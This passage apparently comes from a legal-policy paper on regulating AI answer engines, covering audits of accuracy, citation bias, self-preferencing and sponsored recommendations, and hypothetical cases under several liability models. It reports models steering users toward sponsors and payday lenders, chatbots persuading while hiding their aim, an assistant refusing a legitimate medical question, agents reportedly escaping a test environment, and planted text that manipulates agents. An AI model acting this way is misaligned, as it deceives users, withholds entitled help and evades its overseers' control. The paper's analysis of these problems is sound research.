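The broadcasters told the assistants to use the broadcasters' own material where possible, so the results do not show how often ordinary news answers go wrong. The raters also worked for organisations with an interest in how assistants treat the news, and they did not rate search results or human summaries for comparison. The results depended heavily on the choice of questions. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

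That spread is a real example of the clustering described in the hotel example. Each question produced about 90 answers, and if the correlation between answers to the same question were only 0.05, the 2,709 answers would give about as much information as 500 independent ones. Gemini's poor result is more reliable than the overall 45%, because all four assistants answered the same questions and the gap between Gemini and the others is wide.

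*German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reported on the Munich judgment in June 2026 and mentioned a recent study that found frequent errors and unsupported facts in AI Overviews. In one of two studies from that year that measured these problems, Xu and colleagues broke 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages the overview cited. They found that 11.0% of the claims lacked proper support. Of all the claims, 7.0% appeared on none of the cited pages, 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page, and 1.4% were ones on which the cited pages disagreed with each other.

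The 11% figure is probably too high. The researchers did not read cited posts on social media and video sites, and if those posts supported every doubtful claim they could have supported, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers saved them, so correct forecasts looked unsupported. More than half of the queries were about sport, and the health result, in which 94.8% of claims had support, came from only 74 overviews. Someone suing over a false statement would benefit from saving the cited pages at the same time as the answer.

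The other study, by the AI company Oumi, tested whether the answers were true by running 4,326 Google searches based on SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions. According to Search Engine Land, the overviews were right 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2, with Gemini 3. But The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% of the total to about 40%.

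Google objected that the benchmark contains errors, according to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*. Oumi also used AI to grade the answers, and The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) points out that the grader can make mistakes. If Oumi used the same questions and grader in both months, these objections affect the overall accuracy rate more than the change over time.

The two studies are relevant to different legal questions. A true statement that no linked page supports is not grounds for a defamation case, but it weakens an operator's claim to protection under Section 230.

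### Which sources the assistants cite

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations from 24,069 conversations on a website where people compare AI search tools. About 9% of the citations were to news outlets. OpenAI's models gave 67.3% of their news citations to the 20 outlets they cited most, compared with 31.9% for Google's models and 28.5% for Perplexity's, each measured on its own top 20. Reuters alone received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models.

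A rule against excessive concentration would have to specify how to measure it. The Gini index, which is 0 if every outlet gets the same number of citations and close to 1 if one outlet gets nearly all of them, ranks the companies differently. OpenAI is still the most concentrated at 0.83, but Perplexity (0.77) scores worse than Google (0.69). Perplexity cited 1,430 news outlets, many of them only once or twice, while Google cited 881. Each rarely cited outlet makes the distribution more unequal, so Perplexity could improve its score by no longer citing small newspapers.

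Citations look less concentrated when researchers count every kind of website. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that the 25 most-cited sites received 23.8% of all citations across four AI search engines, and few of those sites were news outlets. Ordinary search can be more concentrated than AI search. In Xu and colleagues' data, the five most common sites supplied 47% of the links on Google's first page but 20% of the citations in AI Overviews. A small newspaper that complains of concentration in AI Overviews may therefore be worse off under ordinary search.

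Citing a wider range of sources does not necessarily mean citing better ones. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared Google's overviews on medical questions with the top five ordinary results. The overviews cited 44.4% of those results. They relied more on commercial health publishers, while the ordinary results included more university hospitals and government health services. A government health service could use this as evidence that overviews treat it differently, but to support a common carrier claim, it would still have to show that its pages answered the questions as well as the cited pages did.

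### Political slant

Yang rated each news outlet by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared its articles on Twitter. Of the citations by Google's models, 26.3% went to left-leaning outlets and 0.8% to right-leaning ones. The figures were 23.6% and 1.2% for Perplexity, and 14.5% and 0.3% for OpenAI. Nearly all the other citations went to centrist outlets.

Yang calls this a pronounced liberal bias. The gap is too large to be chance, but how to interpret it depends on the baseline. Earlier audits found a similar lean in ordinary Google results, so the assistants may have inherited it. All three companies' models also strongly preferred outlets that experts rate as reliable. If right-leaning outlets score lower on those ratings on average, favoring reliable outlets would produce the same pattern as favoring left-leaning ones. A law against viewpoint discrimination would have to specify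 whether the operator is responsible in that case.

Users are unlikely to pressure operators to change. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, Yang found no sign that people preferred an answer because of the politics or quality of its sources.

The wording of an answer can be slanted even if its sources are balanced. Grossman and colleagues asked AI Overviews and Gemini 1,000 debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to slow global warming. They found that 33.4% of the AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. These figures show that the answers sometimes take sides, but not whether they consistently favor one political direction. To test for that, a regulator could ask each question in two opposite forms, such as whether a country should admit more immigrants and whether it should admit fewer. An assistant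 that says yes to both is agreeing with the user, while one that says yes only to the first has taken a position.

### Self-preferencing and sponsored answers

Grossman and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of self-preferencing. AI Overviews used pages from google.com and YouTube, which Google owns, for a significantly larger share of queries than ordinary Google results did. A competitor would still need to show that its own pages were as useful, because a video may be the best answer to a question about repairing a tap, and most online videos are on YouTube.

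An assistant can also favour its operator without being told to. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) told models which company had made them, sometimes falsely, and measured their attitudes to the companies and their chief executives. The models favoured whichever company they were told had made them, even a fictional one. Operators routinely tell an assistant its name and maker, and that alone might bias its recommendations. The study measured only attitudes, so someone would have to repeat it with real shopping questions to find out.

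Researchers have mostly tested sponsorship by instructing the model to favour a sponsor and checking whether it did. The best-known example is the sponsored-flight test in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026). When Maier and colleagues repeated it on 12 models, ten of them new, the share of answers that recommended the sponsored flight ranged from 17% to 81%. In a separate test, two OpenAI models promoted payday lenders to a user in financial trouble in all 200 trials. These results support a preventive rule, but they are not evidence that any operator has sold recommendations.

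*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how promotion affects people's choices. In two experiments, 2,012 frequent readers chose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so people would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time if the system had no influence. Random selection made this baseline cleaner than any available to an audit of a real service.

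| How the system promoted the sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed them first, without persuasion | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot that persuaded while hiding its aim | 40.7% |

The difference the labels made was small enough to be chance. Only 22% of participants said they noticed any bias when the chatbot openly tried to persuade them, and 15% when it hid its aim. A regulator that waits for complaints will therefore miss most cases. The experiment does not show that the chatbot left participants worse off, since those it persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. A claimant would have trouble proving damages on these facts, but could still prove disloyalty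 under a rule that does not require harm.

### Intent, personalisation and model updates

Testing an assistant's answers can show what it did but cannot prove intent, which depends on what people at the operator knew and wanted. Yang acknowledges that an outside study cannot tell whether a pattern comes from the language model, the search system or the way the engine selects citations. Evidence that could settle the question of intent includes the assistant's instructions, the goals the operator trained it towards, and internal experiments comparing revenue from different versions. A claimant can ask a court to order disclosure, and approved researchers may get some of the data under Article 40 of the DSA. A legislature could also make intent matter less, for example by adopting Kolt's proposed presumption of disloyalty, which would leave the operator to explain a proven bias in the assistant's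 answers.

These audits also provide little evidence about personalised answers, because most of them used logged-out sessions or programming interfaces. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries from one author's Google account. The sources differed from those in the automated runs no more than two automated runs differed from each other. This is mildly reassuring for AI Overviews, but it comes from one person's account, and ChatGPT's saved memories may have a larger effect.

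Averaging results across users can hide personalisation completely. If an assistant cited a newspaper 10 points more often for conservatives and 10 points less often for an equal number of liberals, a test that averaged the two groups would find no difference. To detect this, a regulator could build test accounts with contrasting histories, or recruit volunteers to share the answers the assistant gives them, much as Pew's panel shared its browsing.

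A model update can make any of these results obsolete. Wu and colleagues' results for GPT-4o implied that it recommended the sponsored flight about 71% of the time. Maier and colleagues later measured 45% for a model with the same name, probably because OpenAI had changed it. The BBC's own journalists found significant problems in 51% of answers in their first study and 37% in the second, although the second used free versions of the assistants.

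An operator can answer an audit by saying that its current model behaves differently from the one tested, and may be right. A court considering an order about future conduct should have the same prompts run again on the new version. A claim for past losses depends on the old version, which outsiders may no longer be able to use. Even the old model would not reproduce its answers without the web pages it retrieved at the time, so an evidence rule would have to require operators to keep the model version, its instructions and the retrieved pages for at least a sample of answers.

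## Choosing a model for each part of the service: five cases

Proof that an assistant favours or ignores someone helps them only if the law forbids that treatment, and the three models often differ on whether it does. The five invented cases below involve one assistant with as many users as ChatGPT and the same legal status in Europe.

- A user asks whether a small plumbing firm is reliable. The assistant answers that a court fined the firm for dangerous gas work, but the court had fined a different firm with a similar name.
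- A voter asks who is running for mayor. The assistant names four candidates and leaves out a fifth, who polls at 2%.
- A shopper asks for a good washing machine. The assistant recommends one that costs €480 and pays the operator a 5% commission (€24), although an equally good one costs €430 and pays nothing.
- A local newspaper refuses to license its articles to the operator. It still admits the operator's search crawler, but the assistant stops citing it.
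- A patient asks about a treatment that doctors disagree on. The assistant replies that it cannot discuss the subject.

The carrier and fiduciary columns in the table describe what would apply if a legislature enacted those models. The European column describes existing law, including the DSA duties that will apply to ChatGPT by January 2027.

| Case | Publisher | Common carrier | Fiduciary | European rules |
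|---|---|---|---|---|
| False accusation | Forbids the claim | No liability for words carried | Forbids careless advice, but owes the firm nothing | National defamation law applies |
| Missing candidate | Permits the omission | Orders one entry rule for all candidates | Forbids the omission if the voter wanted a full list | Order an assessment of risks to elections |
| Commission | Permits it, subject to advertising law | Forbids favouring the payer, or lets every seller pay | Forbids it without informed consent | Order disclosure of payment for rank |
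| Vanished newspaper | Permits it, subject to competition law | Forbids retaliation | Permits it unless the user loses something important | Order an assessment of risks to media pluralism; German treaty may forbid it |
| Refused treatment question | Permits the refusal | Depends on whether the duty protects users or sources | Orders useful information or an honest referral | Order an assessment of risks to health and free expression |

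### Who could complain, and what they would get

Only the publisher model gives the plumbing firm a strong claim. A German court could order the operator to stop, as in LG München I, where the order provides for fines and for detaining Google's managers for up to six months if the company repeats the claims. An American court would be more likely to award damages for lost customers, if the firm proved at least negligence. In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, Lyons (2026) accepts such suits even though he argues that the First Amendment protects much of what chatbots write. Schneier and Sanders report that the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is already suing in Ontario because Google's AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

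The carrier model would leave the accused firm with nobody to sue. A telephone company is not liable for a caller's lie, but the victim can sue the caller. Here the assistant itself produced the accusation, so there is no equivalent of the caller to sue. Under the fiduciary model, the user might have a claim for careless advice after hiring a more expensive plumber, but the firm would not.

The missing candidate has no claim under the publisher model. Even if the assistant had said that only four people were running, the false statement would not damage her reputation, so defamation law would not cover it. A carrier duty would entitle her to the same entry rule as her rivals, but a neutral rule could still exclude her, such as "everyone above 5% in the polls" instead of "everyone on the ballot".

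American courts would probably reject either rule. Lyons expects them to apply strict scrutiny to laws that impose viewpoint neutrality on chatbots, and to strike those laws down. A private operator also has more freedom to leave out a minor candidate than a public body does, and the Supreme Court has allowed even a public body to do so. In *Arkansas Educational Television Commission v. Forbes* (1998), the Court upheld a state-owned broadcaster's decision to keep an independent candidate, Ralph Forbes, out of a televised debate, because the broadcaster had excluded him for his lack of public support and not for his views.

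A fiduciary's duty would depend on the question. It would be careless to leave the candidate out of an answer to "who is running?" but not out of an answer to "who could win?" The voter could complain but would have lost no money, so the realistic remedy is a regulator's order to correct the answer. In Europe the candidate could complain to a national regulator as a user of the service. The Commission might then press the operator to link to the official list of candidates, though the candidate would have no right to appear in any particular answer.

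For the washing machine, the fiduciary model offers the clearest remedy. The shopper could claim the €50 overpayment or the operator's €24 profit. Neither sum is worth a lawsuit, but 10,000 such buyers would have lost €500,000 in total, enough to justify action by a regulator. The maker of the cheaper machine would rely on the carrier model. If the law only required equal terms for all sellers, as Ohio proposed for Google's results page, that maker could win the right to pay a 5% commission too, which would not help the shopper. EU consumer law bans search results that conceal payment for a higher ranking, and the preamble to that rule counts an increased commission as payment. The ban probably covers a recommendation in a written answer, but an operator that disclosed the payment could still recommend the more expensive machine.

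The newspaper could sue under a carrier statute, and a court could order the operator to judge the newspaper by the same criteria as other papers. The operator would reply that summarising unlicensed articles risks a copyright claim. That is a reason to stop summarising the paper's articles, but not to stop linking to them. Under the publisher model, the newspaper would have to rely on competition law, which stopped the *Lorain Journal* from punishing businesses that advertised on a rival radio station. Under the fiduciary model, a reader could complain only if the omission mattered to them, for example because no other paper had covered a planning dispute on their street.

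Britain would protect the newspaper better if the operator were Google, because the following rules do not apply to ChatGPT. Google must not lower a publisher's ordinary search ranking because the publisher refuses to let it use its articles in AI Overviews (Stan, 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*). Google has nine months from June 2026 to comply and must also credit publishers with clear links (CBINEWS, 2026, *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项*). On 17 June the CMA made its fair ranking proposal a binding rule, which covers AI Overviews and requires effective ways for businesses to raise concerns. The CMA's *Publisher CR final decision* defines "publisher" as anyone who makes content available on the web, so the plumbing firm would have the same control over the content of its website.

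The carrier model is ambiguous in the patient's case. A telephone company may not refuse a call because of its subject, so an assistant with a similar duty to serve every user would have to answer. An assistant with a duty to treat sources equally could refuse, because it ignores every source on the treatment alike. A drafter therefore has to state whether the duty protects users or sources.

A fiduciary could decline to answer the question if it did so honestly. A lawyer may turn down work outside their competence but should say so in time for the client to find someone else. By analogy, the assistant could say that it does not cover the treatment and direct the patient to a specialist or an official guideline, but it could not suggest that no evidence exists. To win damages, the patient would have to prove that the refusal caused harm, such as a delay in treatment. The DSA also lets users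 claim compensation for losses caused by a breach of the act, but the patient would have to link that single refusal to a failure in the operator's risk measures.

Calling the refusal a design defect might not avoid the First Amendment. Lyons criticises the use of that approach in *Garcia* because the alleged harm came entirely from what the chatbot said. He compares *Garcia* to *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), in which the Supreme Court protected offensive protesters at a military funeral from a claim for emotional distress. A claim that an assistant should have discussed a treatment is at least as directly about content.

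### Where the duties collide

Loyalty and equal treatment conflict when a user wants unequal treatment. If a reader says they cannot pay for news, a loyal assistant would leave out a paywalled local newspaper, while a strict equality rule would require including it. A rule that forbids specific reasons for omitting a source avoids most of this conflict. The operator could omit the paper because the reader asked for free sources, but not because the paper refused a licence. The exception for user preferences should cover only those the user has stated. Otherwise an operator could claim to have inferred from someone's browsing that they prefer the papers it has licensed.

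A duty to include material also conflicts with liability for that material. Suppose a law required the assistant to show a statement from every candidate for mayor, and the fifth candidate used hers to accuse the plumbing firm of bribery. The American station WDAY faced this problem in 1956, when A. C. Townley, a minor candidate for the Senate in North Dakota, demanded the same airtime as his rivals. Federal law required the station to broadcast his speech uncensored, and in it he accused a farmers' organisation of conspiring to set up a communist group. The organisation sued, but in *Farmers Educational & Cooperative Union v. WDAY* (1959), the Supreme Court held that the station was immune because the law had barred it from censoring the speech.

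A statute for assistants could copy this arrangement by protecting the operator whenever it shows the required statement word for word, while still letting the firm sue the candidate. The protection should not cover a paraphrase, because the model might add something the candidate never said. A statute that made assistants answer medical questions could also protect an operator that accurately reported a named guideline. Without such protection, the patient's right to an answer would expose the operator to a lawsuit over each mistake, and any operator still allowed to refuse would have good reason to.

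Editorial freedom makes bias harder to prove, though less than operators might hope. Suppose the assistant cited the newspaper in 60 of 200 test answers before the newspaper refused the licence and in none of 200 afterwards. As with other audits, the test would show a change, but the reason would be in the operator's records. In *Herbert v. Lando* (1979), a retired army officer suing over a CBS television report wanted to question its producer about his editorial decisions. The Supreme Court allowed it because the officer had to prove what the producer believed at the time.

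The newspaper needs a valid lawsuit before it can demand the operator's ranking records. In such a lawsuit, the operator could not withhold them merely by calling them editorial. But under the publisher model, the operator can usually leave the newspaper out lawfully, whatever its reason. If a statute forbade retaliation for refusing a licence, the reason would matter, and the newspaper could then ask for the records.

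### Making one company answer for everything its AI says

Schneier and Sanders would treat an AI system as the agent of whoever deploys it, so that a company answers for its chatbot as it would for an employee. They want to stop internet companies from claiming to be carriers or publishers as it suits them. They cite Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused. The airline lost the case after arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

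This rule would compensate the plumbing firm for the false accusation and make an operator responsible if its assistant bought the wrong washing machine. Schneier and Sanders accept that some services may become unprofitable as a result. They calculate that Google's AI Overviews make 16,000 errors a second, but this assumes that every search produces an overview. If 18% do, as Pew found in March 2025, the figure is about 2,900 a second. Most of these errors harm nobody, but there are still too many answers for an operator to have people check each one in advance.

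The proposal helps the candidate, the newspaper and the patient much less, because they complain about what the assistant left out. An employer is not usually liable for telling its staff to avoid a subject, and strict liability for mistakes would give it more reason to tell them that. A company can reasonably claim to be a carrier when it passes a user's words to another assistant and a publisher when its own model writes a reply. Its positions become inconsistent when it claims both roles for the same sentence, for example by calling the accusation its own expression to defeat a regulation and other people's information to defeat the plumber's claim.

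### Different duties for different functions

Volokh would vary an online company's duties by function, while Narechania and Sitaraman would vary them by layer of the AI industry. The five cases support a similar division within an answer engine:

| Part of the service | Most suitable duty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the index and to users' devices | Equal terms for competing assistants | Does not get any website cited |
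| Choice of sources | Editorial freedom, except for forbidden reasons such as payment or retaliation | The reason is hard to prove |
| Written statements | A publisher's liability, with time to correct errors after a complaint | Still rewards silence |
| Personal recommendations and purchases | Loyalty to the user | Operators may call recommendations information |

The boundaries would cause disputes, because one reply can perform several functions. In the answer about washing machines, the assistant selects reviews, describes two products and recommends one. If only recommendations carried a duty of loyalty, the operator could drop the word "recommend" and list the €480 machine first. A drafter could prevent this by defining a recommendation by its effect, so that any ordering of products for a particular user counted as one. The operator could still describe both machines in its own words.

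Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), from a German law firm, favours a milder rule for written statements, called "managed responsibility". Operators would trace answers to their sources, investigate substantiated complaints and correct errors, but would not automatically become the publisher of every sentence. The firm finds support in the EU's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which emphasises documentation and risk management. The code is weak support because it is not binding and does not settle who is liable for a false statement. The approach would suit an operator that corrected the accusation against the plumber within a day. It would be less fair to the plumber if a customer had cancelled a large job that morning, unless the law also made the operator pay for harm that reasonable checks would have prevented.

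### Generative AI as digital media

Abiri regards generative AI as the next stage of search engines and social media, and wants regulators to adapt the tools proposed for those services. These include stronger competition and fiduciary duties, and a conditional liability shield for companies that can show they respond reasonably to unlawful uses in general. He also prefers the DSA to the EU's AI Act because the DSA's duties grow with a service's reach, while the AI Act sorts systems by risk category. When he wrote, he thought the DSA probably did not cover generative AI, but much of his preferred approach will apply to ChatGPT once its new duties begin.

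His most distinctive proposal is that journalists, universities and charities in each country help write an assistant's detailed rules and review its output, and that operators adapt their models to each region. In the candidate's case, local journalists could decide when an answer should list everyone on the ballot. In the patient's case, national medical bodies could explain how doctors in that country view the treatment. Those views may differ from the advice in the American sources that make up most of a model's training data.

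But whoever chooses these organisations largely determines the answer, since a medical association and a patients' group may disagree about the treatment. If the state chooses them and makes the operator follow their advice, an American court would probably treat this as compelled speech. If the operator chooses them, it keeps most of its power. The conditional shield, meanwhile, could let an operator with a generally reasonable system escape liability for the one false sentence that ruined the plumber.

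An answer engine's model generates its own statements, a legally important difference from social media that the comparison also understates. Abiri recognises that courts may therefore deny answer engines the protection of Section 230. He presents his tools as the right starting point for debate and does not claim they solve these problems.

### Agents that act as well as answer

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a US Senate bill, combines two of the models. Senator Mark Warner released it as a discussion draft in June and introduced it on 21 July as S. 5051. Online services with more than 50 million American customers would have to admit users' authorised AI agents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, which resembles a carrier's duty. The agents would owe their users loyalty and care, as a fiduciary does. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026)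 gives the example of an Amazon customer who could send her own agent to shop there. If she used Amazon's Alexa instead, Alexa would have to serve her interests and not Amazon's.

The draft defines online providers to include AI services, so ChatGPT could have both kinds of duty. It would have to admit competing agents if it had enough American customers, and its own agent would owe loyalty to its users.

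Suppose the assistant buys the €480 washing machine on a large shopping site. The June draft forbids an agent to manage purchases in a way that benefits itself "to the detriment of the user". The user cannot waive this protection, so disclosing the commission would not make the purchase lawful. Ordinary agency law is more lenient because it lets a client consent to a conflict of interest. But if both machines cost €430, the draft would seem to allow the commission, because the user would lose nothing.

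The wording may leave a loophole, because the commission goes to the company that provides the agent and not to the software. Separate bans on foreseeable harm and on defying the user's reasonable expectations would probably close it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce the act and count each affected user as a separate violation, so 10,000 overcharged shoppers could lead to a large fine. The act lists users, platforms and agents as parties that could file complaints, but not the maker of the cheaper machine.

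The larger gap for answer engines is that the draft covers only agents authorised to deal with a large platform on the user's behalf. If the assistant recommends the expensive machine and the shopper then buys it without the assistant's help, the duty of loyalty would probably not apply. An operator could therefore keep its commissions by having the assistant recommend products but not buy them.

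Goodman doubts that anyone can yet enforce the duties. The draft requires agents to keep records of their actions, but there is no reliable way to record why an agent acted. An agent also has to infer what its user wants, and a plausible mistake can look like disloyalty. If the assistant chose the expensive machine, a regulator might struggle to tell whether it did so because the shopper had once praised the brand or because of the commission. She also notes that the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) lets the president dismiss FTC commissioners, which makes it riskier to give the FTC power over which agents may operate.

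The American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill leaves open who pays for honest mistakes. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that costs far more than expected, the loss could fall on the user, the hotel, the booking site or the agent's provider. Sellers may also plant text on their pages to manipulate agents, and the line between that and advertising is unclear. Security is another concern. On the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Under the June draft, a platform could refuse agents that failed reasonable security standards, but it would have to report the refusal to the FTC, and the provider could appeal.

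Pattison and colleagues argue that people who are allowed to use a service should normally have the right to send an agent in their place. Platforms and agents would have to be open with each other, and platforms could restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm, by the least restrictive means. This would require new law. In Amazon's suit against Perplexity over shopping agents, the court's preliminary approach requires an agent to have permission from the platform as well as the user.

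Under these principles, a subscriber's agent could read articles that the newspaper had refused to license to the agent's operator. The newspaper could object if the operator kept the articles to train its model, because the subscriber had not authorised that. It probably could not block the agent merely to protect its advertising revenue. Pattison and colleagues reason that an agent, unlike a friend who borrows a password, gains nothing for itself from reading. But the operator gains, because it sells the service that reads the articles. With enough subscribers, it could offer much of what a licence would have covered without paying for one. Pattison and colleagues suggest that agents make small payments for what they read, which would reduce this problem if publishers could set the price.

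Goodman observes that the AI AGENT Act avoids the most serious First Amendment objections by regulating only commerce. That limit also means the Act would not help the candidate or the patient. She hopes the technical standards it creates would make it easier for people to use agents they choose themselves for things other than shopping. A voter could then have an independent agent compare several assistants' lists of candidates, and would have a better chance of finding the fifth candidate.
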